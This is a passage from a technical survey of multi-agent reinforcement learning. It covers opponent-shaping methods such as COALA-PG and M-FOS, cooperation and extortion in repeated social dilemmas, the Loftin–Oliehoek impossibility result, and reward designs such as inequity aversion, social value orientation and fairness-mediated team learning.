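Meulemans and colleagues also derived a method that estimates the same effects from play alone, the co-agent learning-aware policy gradient (COALA-PG).

A self-interested learner plays B games in parallel, then updates its strategy from all of them together. It repeats this over many episodes. As in Shaper, the shaping agent's network remembers the earlier episodes. Afterwards, COALA-PG makes each of the shaper's actions more or less likely according to

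(return from the rest of this episode in this game) / B + (average return per game from all later episodes).

Suppose B is 16. One action supplies about a sixteenth of the evidence for the learner's next update, so its effect on later returns is small. COALA-PG divides the current episode's return by 16 to put the immediate and later effects on the same scale. It then sums the contributions from all 16 games instead of averaging them, so the total signal doesn't shrink as B grows. The policy-gradient version of M-FOS omits the division, so immediate rewards far outweigh the effect on the learner.

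In the prisoner's dilemma, each course of learning had 20 episodes of 10 rounds. Against self-interested learners, COALA-PG agents encouraged cooperation early on and exploited it towards the end, while agents using the M-FOS rule defected from the start and earned less.

The researchers then trained agents in a mixed population, where 75% of co-players were self-interested learners and the rest were other shapers. No agent knew which kind it faced. COALA-PG agents learned to extort the self-interested learners and cooperate with each other. Agents with the same network but trained with the M-FOS rule ended in mutual defection. COALA-PG agents also ended in mutual defection when the researchers removed the self-interested learners.

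COALA-PG also worked in CleanUp-lite, a small grid game in which two players collect apples. Apples grow more slowly as a river fills with dirt, and each player would rather let the other clean it. Players can also "zap" each other, freezing them for five steps. COALA-PG agents got self-interested learners to clean more and zap less. The learners were still better off than with shapers trained by the other methods, because there were more apples to collect. When COALA-PG agents played each other after training in a mixed population, they divided the cleaning more evenly than agents trained by the other methods.

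### Learning about a co-player during the game

In these experiments, the self-interested learners updated their parameters often and the shapers rarely. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed this division. Their agents are sequence models, neural networks that choose each move using the whole history of the game. Such an agent can adjust to its co-player within a game without changing its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Training then changes the parameters between games. The same agent can therefore be vulnerable to extortion within a game and learn, over many games, to extort others.

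The agents played 100-round games with the donation-game payoffs. Half of their games were against fixed memory-one strategies drawn at random, and half against another learning agent. They had to work out from the moves what kind of co-player they faced. Weis and colleagues trained some agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method, and others with predictive policy improvement (PPI). PPI trains a model to predict the moves and rewards in a game, then favours actions that lead to higher rewards in simulated continuations. Agents trained by either method came to cooperate with each other.

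Cooperation collapsed into mutual defection when the agents trained only against another learner. It also collapsed when the researchers kept the varied co-players but told each agent whether it faced a learner or a memory-one strategy, and gave it the strategy's probabilities in the second case. These agents didn't need to infer a co-player's strategy from its moves, so they had less reason to develop the adaptability that makes shaping possible.

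For PPI, removing the memory-one co-players also meant replacing the model's pretraining games with random moves, so that comparison changed two things. A2C had no such pretraining and also collapsed, so the change in pretraining is unlikely to explain PPI's collapse.

The researchers then tested the proposed mechanism in stages:

1. They trained a PPI agent only against random memory-one strategies. It learned to identify a new strategy during a game and move towards the best reply.
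2. They froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, earning about 0.9 per round. A2C agents earned about 1.25 in the equivalent test, more than the 1 from mutual cooperation, though their irregular play looked less like ordinary extortion.
3. They trained two of the extortionate agents against each other. Each drew more cooperation from the other during a game, and training then reinforced the change until both PPI agents cooperated.

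The last stage was less reliable with A2C. Pairs of extortioners first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection.

PPI agents might also cooperate for a reason unrelated to extortion. A PPI agent uses one model to predict both its own moves and its co-player's, so it could learn to treat its own cooperation as a sign that the other will cooperate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines an equilibrium for such agents, in which each agent does the best it can given its beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. In this equilibrium, two identical agents can cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. But this can't fully explain the results of Weis and colleagues. A2C agents, which have no such predictive model, also learned to cooperate, and PPI agents that trained only against each other defected.

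### How much depends on the training population

Extortioners don't cooperate when they first meet. In the DUOS tournament, M-FOS and Shaper had trained only against self-interested learners, and their networks stayed fixed during play. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS scored 1.42 per round against Shaper, and Shaper scored 1.35, where mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 3. In Chicken, they scored 0.06 and 0.26, though both could have scored 3 by swerving. Lee and colleagues also tested a version of M-FOS that trained first against self-interested learners and then gradually switched to another M-FOS agent. Two agents trained this way scored 2.99 each in the prisoner's dilemma. Training against other shapers therefore matters, as well as training against learners.

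The two kinds of training can come one after the other, as in that version of M-FOS, so the population doesn't have to be permanently mixed. The varied co-players don't have to be learners either, since Weis and colleagues used fixed strategies. A variant of DUOS that trained only against copies of itself reached full cooperation within about ten matches. But DUOS credits each copy with the average of the copies' payoffs, so that result doesn't show that purely self-interested shapers could do the same.

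Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce COALA-PG. Their version shaped self-interested learners, but in the mixed population it scored 0.035 on a test with a pass mark of 0.5. Meulemans and colleagues had released no code, so the failure may come from the reconstruction rather than the method. Nobody has yet independently confirmed the cooperation that COALA-PG agents reached in a mixed population.

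### When one shaper is more capable

Shapers can cooperate even when they use different methods. Meulemans and colleagues trained COALA-PG and M-FOS agents against each other and against self-interested learners. COALA-PG earned an average reward of 0.850 per round and M-FOS earned 0.853, both close to the 1 that mutual cooperation gives. M-FOS agents trained without COALA-PG had ended in mutual defection, so a more effective shaper can improve the outcome for a less effective one.

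A shaping agent can also exploit a weaker one if it has enough opportunities to observe how the other learns. Meulemans and colleagues did not pair COALA-PG with LOLA because they expected COALA-PG to extort it. COALA-PG would have repeatedly observed LOLA's entire course of learning, while each new LOLA agent started without information from earlier encounters. M-FOS had already exploited LOLA under similar conditions.

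Without that practice, M-FOS had a much smaller advantage over LOLA. In the DUOS tournament, where M-FOS had trained only against self-interested learners, it earned 1.66 against LOLA, and LOLA earned 1.53. Against a self-interested learner, M-FOS earned 3.88 and the learner earned 1.08. A stronger shaper is most dangerous to a weaker one when only the stronger one can keep learning from their encounters.

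### More than two players

With three or more players, a shaper has to influence several learners at once, and a learner can't easily retaliate against just one co-player. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended Shaper to games with three to five players. A single Shaper usually raised the group's total payoff compared with self-interested learners alone, but the improvement shrank as the number of players grew.

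The effect of adding more shapers depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players' total reward was highest when about a third of them were shapers. When shapers were the majority, they exploited the remaining learners so heavily that the total fell. In Snowdrift, where a single player can clear the snow for everyone, extra shapers helped because they could coordinate on which learner would do the work.

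Shapers had more trouble in a stag hunt and a shared-resource game, where cooperation pays only if enough players take part. Two shapers coordinated in three-player games, with one cooperating and the other defecting, but larger groups failed to coordinate. Group size alone doesn't determine the difficulty. The resource game required three cooperators with either four or five players, and players choosing at random would reach that number 31% of the time with four players but 50% with five.

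The argument that mutual extortion leads to cooperation has strong support only for two players. Souly and colleagues trained their shapers in groups and kept the groups that did best, so shapers could gain by jointly exploiting the learners instead of giving way to one another.

### No learner can cooperate with every partner

A shaper trained in one population may meet a partner that adapts in an unfamiliar way. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no learning algorithm is guaranteed to do well with every adaptive partner, even in a game where the players only have to choose the same action.

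In this model, Alice chooses a learning algorithm without knowing Bob's strategy. Her regret is the difference between her long-run average payoff and the one she would have earned by playing the best single action from the start, given how Bob would have reacted.

Some partners make regret unavoidable because they never forgive. Suppose Bob rewards one of two actions with a payoff of 2, but if Alice ever plays the other, he switches permanently to a safe action that gives her 1. Alice doesn't know which action he wants, so she can do no better than guess, which earns her 1.5 on average.

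Loftin and Oliehoek therefore restricted Bob to "open-ended" strategies. Against such a strategy, if Alice commits to an action for good, her long-run average payoff doesn't depend on what happened before. Early mistakes do no permanent damage, but Bob may take any length of time to respond. This condition allows ordinary learning rules such as fictitious play, in which Bob chooses the best reply to the mix of actions Alice has played so far. If Alice has played one action for 1,000 rounds, she may have to play another for more than 1,000 before Bob changes his reply.

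The theorem concerns a game with N actions, where N is at least 3. Alice earns 1 when her action matches Bob's and 0 otherwise. For any algorithm she chooses, there is an open-ended strategy for Bob that leaves her with a regret of at least

½ [(N − 2)/N − δ]²,

where δ can be as small as one likes. The bound is about 0.06 with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows.

The proof shows that Alice is vulnerable whether or not she eventually stops exploring. If she eventually settles on one action, Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on, he matches only the action she was least likely to choose, so she probably never discovers that it would have earned her 1 in every round. If Alice never stops exploring, Bob plays at random each time she switches, and starts to match her only after she has stayed with an action longer than she is likely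 to. Any action would have been rewarded if she had stuck with it, but she nearly always switches too soon. An algorithm that sometimes settles and sometimes doesn't is vulnerable to one of these two strategies.

Bob has to know Alice's algorithm in advance, and he chooses without regard to his own payoff. The theorem therefore describes the worst possible partner rather than a typical one. For algorithms that may or may not settle, a computer might be unable to carry out Bob's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm could succeed against every computable open-ended partner.

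Guarantees are possible under stronger assumptions. If a fixed number of rounds is always enough to judge how well an action works, existing algorithms can eventually do as well as the best action. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that Bob adapts only in ways that make sense given his beliefs about Alice. For example, he might use a complicated strategy only if he expects it to earn more than a simple one. They did not find an algorithm with a guarantee under this assumption. The theorem is consistent with shapers learning to cooperate in a mixed population, because those shapers trained with particular kinds of partner. However, no choice of training partners could guarantee success with all the others.

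## Rewards that count other agents' payoffs

Most shapers try to raise only their own payoff. A designer can instead make other agents' payoffs count towards a learner's reward, without changing the learning algorithm. Most studies of this idea give the altered reward to every agent. That is a much easier test than giving it to one agent among self-interested partners, because no self-interested agent is left to exploit the others.

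### Ways to combine payoffs

The simplest altered reward is a weighted sum. In the version Willis and colleagues use, an agent in a group of n keeps a share s of its own reward and receives an equal part of what each of the others gives up:

R′<sub>i</sub> = sR<sub>i</sub> + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> R<sub>j</sub>.

At s = 1 the agent is self-interested, and at s = 1/n it counts everyone equally, which researchers call a team reward. In the donation game, cooperating raises the weighted sum when s is below b/(b + c), which is 2/3 when b = 2 and c = 1. This condition doesn't depend on the partner's behaviour, so the agent cooperates even with a partner that always defects.

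Social value orientation (SVO) comes from psychology. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes competitive people as maximizing their lead over others, prosocial people as maximizing collective welfare, and altruistic people as maximizing others' benefit. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a reward based on an angle:

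θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

U = own reward − w |θ<sub>SVO</sub> − θ|.

The target angle θ<sub>SVO</sub> is 0° for an individualistic agent, 45° for one that wants equal rewards and 90° for an altruist, and w sets how much the target matters. The angle compared with this target depends only on the ratio of the rewards, so a 45° agent gets no penalty whether everyone earns 10 or everyone earns 1.

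Inequity aversion subtracts one penalty for earning less than others and another for earning more. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published the standard formula in 1999:

U<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub> − [α/(N − 1)] Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> max(r<sub>j</sub> − r<sub>i</sub>, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> max(r<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>j</sub>, 0).

Here r<sub>i</sub> is agent i's payoff and N is the number of agents. The weight α measures something like envy and β something like guilt. Suppose three agents earn 8, 4 and 2, with α = 1 and β = 0.5:

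| Agent | Payoff | Envy penalty | Guilt penalty | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0.25 × (4 + 6) = 2.5 | 5.5 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 × (6 + 2) = 4 | 0 | −2 |

The guilt penalty can make an agent generous, and the envy penalty can make it willing to punish. If A gives up 1 to raise B's and C's payoffs by 2 each, A's utility rises from 5.5 to 6 and the group's total payoff rises from 14 to 17. If B instead gives up 1 to cut A's payoff by 4, B's utility rises from 1.5 to 2.25, but the group's total falls from 14 to 9.

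Proportional fairness, which engineers first used to share capacity in telecommunications networks, replaces the sum of payoffs with the sum of their logarithms. Maximizing that sum is the same as maximizing the product of the payoffs. Payoffs of 9 and 1 have a larger sum than payoffs of 4 and 4, but a smaller product. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, give each agent the objective

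log R<sub>i</sub> + α Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> log R<sub>j</sub>,

where α is now the weight on other agents. They proved that mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma once α reaches (log T − log R)/(log R − log S).

Logarithms require positive payoffs, so the donation game first needs a constant added to every payoff. Adding 2 gives a threshold of 0.26, and adding 3 gives 0.32, so the amount of altruism required depends on an arbitrary choice. With 2 added, mutual defection remains an equilibrium for every α from 0 to 1, including values above the threshold.

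The next table shows which move each objective favours in a single round of the donation game. The SVO and proportional fairness rows add 2 to each payoff, and the SVO rows assume a large w.

| Objective | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | Defect | Defect |
| Weighted sum, s < 2/3 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| SVO of 90° | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| SVO of 45° | Cooperate | Defect |
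| Inequity aversion, β > 1/3 | Cooperate | Defect |
| Proportional fairness, α = 1 | Cooperate | Either |

A self-interested partner can exploit an agent that favours cooperation whatever its partner does. An agent that dislikes inequality stops cooperating with a defector, but two such agents can still get stuck defecting, because their payoffs are equal when both defect.

### A reward for reciprocating

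Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, designed a reward that depends on how the partner has behaved. Their agent, Reciprocator, estimates the influence of each action, meaning how far it raises or lowers the other player's expected return compared with the acting player's usual behaviour. It keeps a running balance B:

B(t) = B(t − 1) + partner's influence on Reciprocator − Reciprocator's influence on partner.

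At each step it receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus of

B(t − 1) × Reciprocator's influence on partner.

An example is the donation game with two players that usually cooperate half the time, ignoring effects on later rounds. The partner has just cooperated, which gave Reciprocator 2 instead of the expected 1, so the balance is 1. If Reciprocator cooperates, it loses 1 but earns a bonus of 1, for a total of 0. If it defects, it gets only a bonus of −1, so cooperating is better. If the partner had defected, the balance would be −1, and Reciprocator would get −2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

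Zhou and colleagues paired one Reciprocator with one self-interested learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using exact payoffs. On the donation-game scale, Reciprocator earned 0.97 and the learner 0.94, whereas two self-interested learners again earned almost nothing. Changing one agent was enough to bring the pair close to full cooperation, with almost equal payoffs. M-FOS could exploit Reciprocator only slightly, earning 1.02 to Reciprocator's 0.94. In the later DUOS tournament, however, Reciprocator scored no higher than the self-interested learner in the prisoner's dilemma.

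When the players had to learn from sampled rounds, cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Once the learner cooperated predictably, its actions no longer differed from its usual behaviour, so their measured influence shrank towards zero. The bonus shrank too, and Reciprocator began to defect. The learner then defected more, which increased the bonus again and restored cooperation. In Coins, a self-interested learner collected a larger share of coins in its own colour when playing with Reciprocator than with M-FOS, and Reciprocator and the learner both earned positive rewards.

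### Paying others instead

An agent can also keep its own objective and reward others for behaving differently. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives each agent a second learned function that sets how much reward to send to each co-player. The recipient adds this to its ordinary reward and updates its policy. The giver then adjusts the rewards it sends to maximize its own reward from the game after that update, minus a penalty for what it gave. The method, called LIO, is a form of opponent shaping, and the giver remains self-interested.

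The researchers illustrate it with a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, one agent must pull a lever, losing 1 point, before the other can leave through a door and collect 10. Self-interested learners never earn a positive reward, because neither gains by pulling the lever. If the agent at the door gives the other 2 points, the lever-puller ends up with 1 and the agent at the door with 8.

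Adding "pay" to the list of actions doesn't work well, because a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after many updates, while ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes reward within one episode. LIO instead calculates how the payment affects the recipient's behaviour through the recipient's learning update. Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

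Paying a self-interested partner influences it more directly than changing one's own objective does. In the donation game, any payment between 1 and 2 for each cooperative act leaves both players better off than mutual defection. But the game must allow payments, and the payer must be able to see whether its partner cooperated.

The weighted sum can represent either a designer's change to an agent's objective or, as Willis and colleagues describe it, a contract under which agents exchange part of their actual rewards. An agent that sacrifices its own payoff receives compensation under such a contract, but not when its designer has only changed its objective.

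### Cleanup and Harvest

The best-known experiments with altered rewards are in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). The paper introduced two games in which five agents collect apples worth 1 each and can fine one another.

Cleanup poses the same dilemma as the smaller CleanUp-lite, where apples grow only if someone keeps a river clean. The river is away from the apples, so an agent can't collect them while cleaning. Each episode starts with too much waste for apples to grow, so nobody earns anything until someone cleans. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) restates the incentives that Hughes and colleagues measured: agents earn more when all five contribute than when none does, but if four contribute, the fifth earns more by not contributing.

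In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and an area that loses all its apples stays bare for the rest of the episode. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group does better if everyone leaves some apples behind, so agents cooperate by holding back rather than by doing work, as they do in Cleanup.

The Fehr-Schmidt formula compares payoffs from a single decision, but agents in these games collect rewards at different times. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals in which older rewards count for less. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

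Guilt and envy had very different effects:

| Altered reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large improvement with all 5 agents altered; a small share of altered agents is not enough | Small improvement with all 5 altered |
| Envy | No improvement | Large improvement, even with 1 of 5 altered |

When all five agents in Cleanup had the guilt penalty, two of them regularly cleaned the river and the group earned a large total. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) calls these agents "quite exploitable" because cooperation depended on the whole group having the same penalty. Its supplement uses a simple model to explain why. A defector's guilt penalty is proportional to the share of cooperators in the group, since only cooperators earn less than the defector. If everyone else defects, an agent with the guilt penalty can defect too without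 being penalized, so it has no reason to start cleaning.

Envious agents influence others by fining them. A fine lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and the target's by 50, so the sender can narrow the gap between them while losing little. In Harvest, a single envious agent fined those that took too many apples, and the others learned to take fewer. Fines don't have the same effect in Cleanup, where they lower a free rider's payoff without making cleaning any more attractive.

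The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup or the envy penalty in Harvest. Both penalties normally arrive soon after the selfish act, long before the resource collapses, so they help the agents connect the act with its consequences.

Zhou and colleagues argue that inequity-averse agents can't regulate self-interested ones. The results for guilt in Cleanup support this, but the envious agent in Harvest is a counterexample, because it could punish a single offender at little loss to itself. However, the group lost a large part of its gains to fines.

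### Why one agent has less influence in a larger group

Without targeted fines, a lone agent's influence shrinks as the group grows. Suppose each of n players can contribute 1 to a shared fund, which multiplies contributions by k (1 < k < n) and divides the result equally among the players. A contributor gets back only k/n of what it gives.

Contributing increases an agent's weighted sum when s, the share of its own reward that it keeps, is below k/n. With k = 2, s must be below one half in a group of four and below one fifth in a group of ten.

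Reciprocity weakens too. Suppose m of the players stop contributing whenever someone defects. A defector saves 1 − k/n per round and then loses mk/n per round once they respond. For a patient self-interested player, contributing pays only if

m + 1 > n/k.

With k = 2, that takes two reciprocators in a group of four and five in a group of ten. Withholding contributions also hurts the players who cooperated. If one self-interested player defects regardless, the reciprocators stop contributing and the remaining players lose their reason to contribute.

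Willis and colleagues measured the effect of group size in a version of Harvest with six patches of apples. They trained self-interested learners and added players one at a time. With two to four players, the agents kept the apples growing in all five training runs. With five to seven, they stripped the patches and the total collapsed. A larger group on the same land also has fewer apples per player, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of weaker incentives from that of greater scarcity.

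The researchers then gave all seven agents the weighted sum and gradually lowered s. In Harvest, the group recovered once s fell to 0.29, collecting about 540 apples compared with 295 at s = 0.33. At 0.29, an agent values its own apple 2.5 times as much as any one co-player's apple. In Clean Up, their version of Cleanup, the group did best at s = 0.25, where the ratio is 2. A group can therefore cooperate without its agents valuing everyone equally, but all the agents shared rewards in these tests.

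A lone cooperator faces a further problem in Clean Up because, at the standard settings with seven players, waste builds up faster than one agent can remove it. At least two agents have to clean at the same time.

### When every agent has the altered reward

Giving every agent an objective that counts others' payoffs doesn't guarantee a good or fair outcome. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches, drawing five agents for each episode. In some populations, all the agents had the same SVO. In others, each agent's SVO came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. The equality score is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one earns everything.

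| Population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform 45° populations earned almost nothing in Cleanup, perhaps partly because their target rewards equality but not prosperity. The pure altruists earned much more, but their earnings were very unequal. Most worked for the others' benefit, which left a few to collect the apples.

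McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, but their experiments don't separate its effect from that of a higher average SVO. Mixed populations did best in Cleanup at an average of 75°, and no uniform population was trained at that angle. At 45°, the only average both kinds of population shared, mixing made little difference. In one successful mixed population for each game, agents with higher SVOs cleaned more or left more endangered apples alone, and tended to earn less relative to their co-players.

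Xu and colleagues found a similar division of roles with a team reward. They trained seven agents in Cleanup to maximize either the sum of everyone's payoffs or the sum of the logarithms of those payoffs, an objective called proportional fairness. With the plain sum, only two agents learned to harvest, the group ate about 40 apples per episode, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, was near 0.8. With proportional fairness, all seven agents harvested similar amounts and the group ate about 120 apples per episode.

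No objective can lead to a higher total payoff than maximizing the total itself, so the agents trained on the team reward must have failed to learn their best policies. Xu and colleagues suggest they failed because each agent's rewards had little to do with its own actions. Proportional fairness reduces this noise by dividing each co-player's signal by that co-player's expected return. In a separate comparison of weights on other agents' payoffs, the group did best at α = 0.7 and worst at α = 1, where every agent has the same objective. The episodes lasted only 100 steps, and the researchers note that apples grew back too quickly for seven agents to create real scarcity.

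Altruism and fairness can also be part of one formula. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, used

u = [αR<sub>self</sub><sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)R<sub>other</sub><sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>,

where α is the weight on the agent's own return. At ρ = 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. Lower values of ρ give more weight to whoever earns less. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes a weighted product, like proportional fairness, and as ρ falls without limit, only the lower return counts. The formula uses expected future returns, whereas inequity aversion compares rewards that the agents have already received.

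The researchers trained pairs of agents, both with the altered reward (α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2), in a version of Cleanup where half of all cleaning attempts fail. They ran each method ten times and counted an agent as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times per episode.

| Reward for both agents | Runs in which both cleaned | Total reward per step | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
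| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Team reward | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Own reward | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

With ordinary cleaning, the combined reward led both agents to clean in six runs, and inequity aversion did so in three. Even self-interested pairs always ended up with one cleaner and one free rider. In a group of two, a cleaner gets enough apples to make the work worthwhile, so this is an easier dilemma than Cleanup with five or seven players. The combined reward also did best in two-player Harvest, with 0.72 per step against 0.43 for inequity aversion, but each method had only one training run there.

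Changing agents' rewards can't fix a problem that their incentives didn't cause. Willis and colleagues also tested Externality Mushrooms, a game in which five agents choose between mushrooms that benefit only the eater and mushrooms that benefit others too. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the group's total reward. The prosocial mushrooms were the better choice even for a self-interested agent, because eating them made more of them grow, but the agents usually failed to learn this delayed benefit.

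### When equal payoffs are the wrong target

In all these games, the same payoff rules apply to every player. If one agent instead earns more than another for the same behaviour, a reward that penalizes unequal payoffs can punish cooperation. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, illustrate this with two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If the prisoner without the conviction cooperates and the other betrays him, the cooperator serves three years and the betrayer five. Inequity aversion then gives the victim a guilt penalty for being better off than his betrayer.

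The researchers built unequal versions of two-agent Coins and ten-agent Harvest. In one version of each, some agents earned 1.5 per item and others 0.5. In another, some agents' actions had stronger effects, such as a wider beam for removing others from the game. Every agent in a group had the same type of altered reward, and the researchers ran each condition ten times.

Inequity aversion and a 45° SVO both worked badly in Harvest when apples were worth different amounts. Under inequity aversion, the low earners received such heavy envy penalties that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. Under SVO, the low earners aimed their beams at the high earners because removing them narrowed the earnings gap.

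Demir and colleagues made three changes. They measured each agent's recent reward on a scale from the lowest to the highest it had experienced, gave different types of agent different weights on the social penalty, and let agents estimate others' rewards from the agents they could see or communicate with. The new versions led to more cooperation in both games. In Harvest with unequal apples, the low earners no longer singled out the high earners.

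The main comparisons test all three changes together, so they don't show how much each contributed. The researchers also chose the weights by hand for each type of agent. Because the scale depends on experience, an agent that has had only poor outcomes may appear to be doing well.

### How many agents had the altered reward

| Study | Group size | Agents with the altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues, guilt | 5 | All 5 for success in Cleanup |
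| Hughes and colleagues, envy in Harvest | 5 | As few as 1 |
| McKee and colleagues | 5, drawn from 30 | All, with different targets in mixed populations |
| Willis and colleagues, reward sharing | 7 | All |
| Xu and colleagues | 7 | All |
| Wei and colleagues, main tests | 2 | Both |
| Demir and colleagues | 2 or 10 | All |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2 | 1 or both |

Of these research teams, only Hughes and colleagues varied how many learners were altered in a group larger than two. McKee and colleagues varied the mix of objectives, and Xu and colleagues varied the strength of altruism, but neither team altered some agents while leaving the rest purely self-interested.

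Willis and colleagues come closest to such a test, with policies that had finished learning. They mixed cooperative policies, trained with shared rewards, and selfish policies, trained with self-interest, in every proportion from all selfish to all cooperative, and played 225 episodes of each mixture. In Harvest, each additional cooperative policy, including the first, raised the group's total reward. But an agent earned more with a selfish policy, whatever the others did. In Clean Up, the total jumped when the number of cooperative policies rose from one to two. Because the selfish policies were fixed, the test can't show whether self-interested learners would have responded to the cooperators by cooperating more or by exploiting them.

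A group's composition can also matter when no agent's reward is altered. Wolfe and Plotkin found that a population of purely self-interested gradient learners can reach cooperation if some learn faster than others. Each learner in their model adjusts to the whole population at once. Wolfe and Plotkin don't know whether the result would hold if each learner met only a sample of the others.

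## One fairness-minded learner against a self-interested one

Giving only one learner an other-regarding objective is risky, because its self-interested partner can exploit it. McAvoy and colleagues designed a learning rule for this situation, fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL). An FMTL learner raises the two players' total payoff when their payoffs are close and narrows the gap when they are not. In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, only 6% of pairs of self-interested learners reached an efficient outcome. When an FMTL learner replaced one of the two, more than 99% of pairs did, although the other learner still pursued only its own payoff.

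### Two objectives and a weight

Let π<sub>X</sub> be the long-run payoff of the FMTL learner and π<sub>Y</sub> that of its partner. The FMTL learner has two objectives, one for efficiency and one for fairness:

V<sub>E</sub> = π<sub>X</sub> + π<sub>Y</sub>

V<sub>F</sub> = −|π<sub>X</sub> − π<sub>Y</sub>|.

Neither objective favours the learner over its partner. If the two players swapped payoffs, both scores would stay the same.

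Both players learn by the random local search described earlier. At each step, one of them considers a candidate strategy in which each probability of cooperating differs from its current value by at most 0.1. A self-interested learner adopts the candidate if it would raise the learner's own payoff. An FMTL learner picks one of its two objectives at random and adopts the candidate if it scores higher on that objective. It ignores the other objective in that step, so it may accept a fairer strategy that lowers the total payoff or a more efficient one that widens the gap between the players' payoffs.

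The probability of picking efficiency depends on the current payoff gap, d:

ω = exp(−d²/2σ²).

The parameter σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates. McAvoy and colleagues used σ = 0.1 in the donation game.

| Payoff gap d | ω at σ = 0.1 | ω at σ = 0.25 | ω at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.61 |

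At σ = 0.1, a learner whose payoff equals its partner's always tries to raise their combined payoff. Once the gap between their payoffs reaches 0.3, it tries to narrow the gap 99% of the time.

### A way out of mutual defection

Two self-interested learners that start by always defecting never stop. McAvoy and colleagues use a short sequence of learning steps to illustrate how a pair with one FMTL learner can stop always defecting. The table below follows the same sequence with simpler strategies and illustrative numbers. Player X uses FMTL with σ = 0.1 and cooperates with probability p after Y cooperates and q after Y defects. Player Y is self-interested. As in the original example, a candidate strategy can change each probability by up to 0.2, which shortens the sequence.

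| Step | X's strategy (p, q) | Y's behaviour | X's payoff | Y's payoff | X's weight on efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | Always defects | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| a. X raises the total | (0.2, 0.02) | Always defects | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| b. X raises the total again | (0.4, 0.1) | Always defects | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| c. Y considers cooperating but declines | (0.4, 0.1) | Always defects | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
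| d. X narrows the gap | (0.6, 0.04) | Always defects | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| e. Y starts to cooperate | (0.6, 0.04) | Cooperates in 10% of rounds | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.99 |

In steps a and b, X occasionally cooperates even though Y never does. Each time X cooperates, its own payoff falls by 1 and Y's rises by 2, so the total rises. A self-interested learner in X's place would have rejected step a, and none of the later steps would have followed.

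In step c, Y considers cooperating in 10% of rounds. X's reciprocity, p − q, is only 0.3, so Y's payoff would fall from 0.20 to 0.16. Y now earns 0.30 more than X, and X almost always picks the fairness objective. In step d, X narrows the gap by cooperating less often after Y defects. X's reciprocity is now 0.56, above the threshold of 1/2, so when Y considers cooperating again, Y's payoff rises from 0.08 to 0.09. Both players now earn more than they did at the start, and their payoffs are close enough for X to go back to raising the total.

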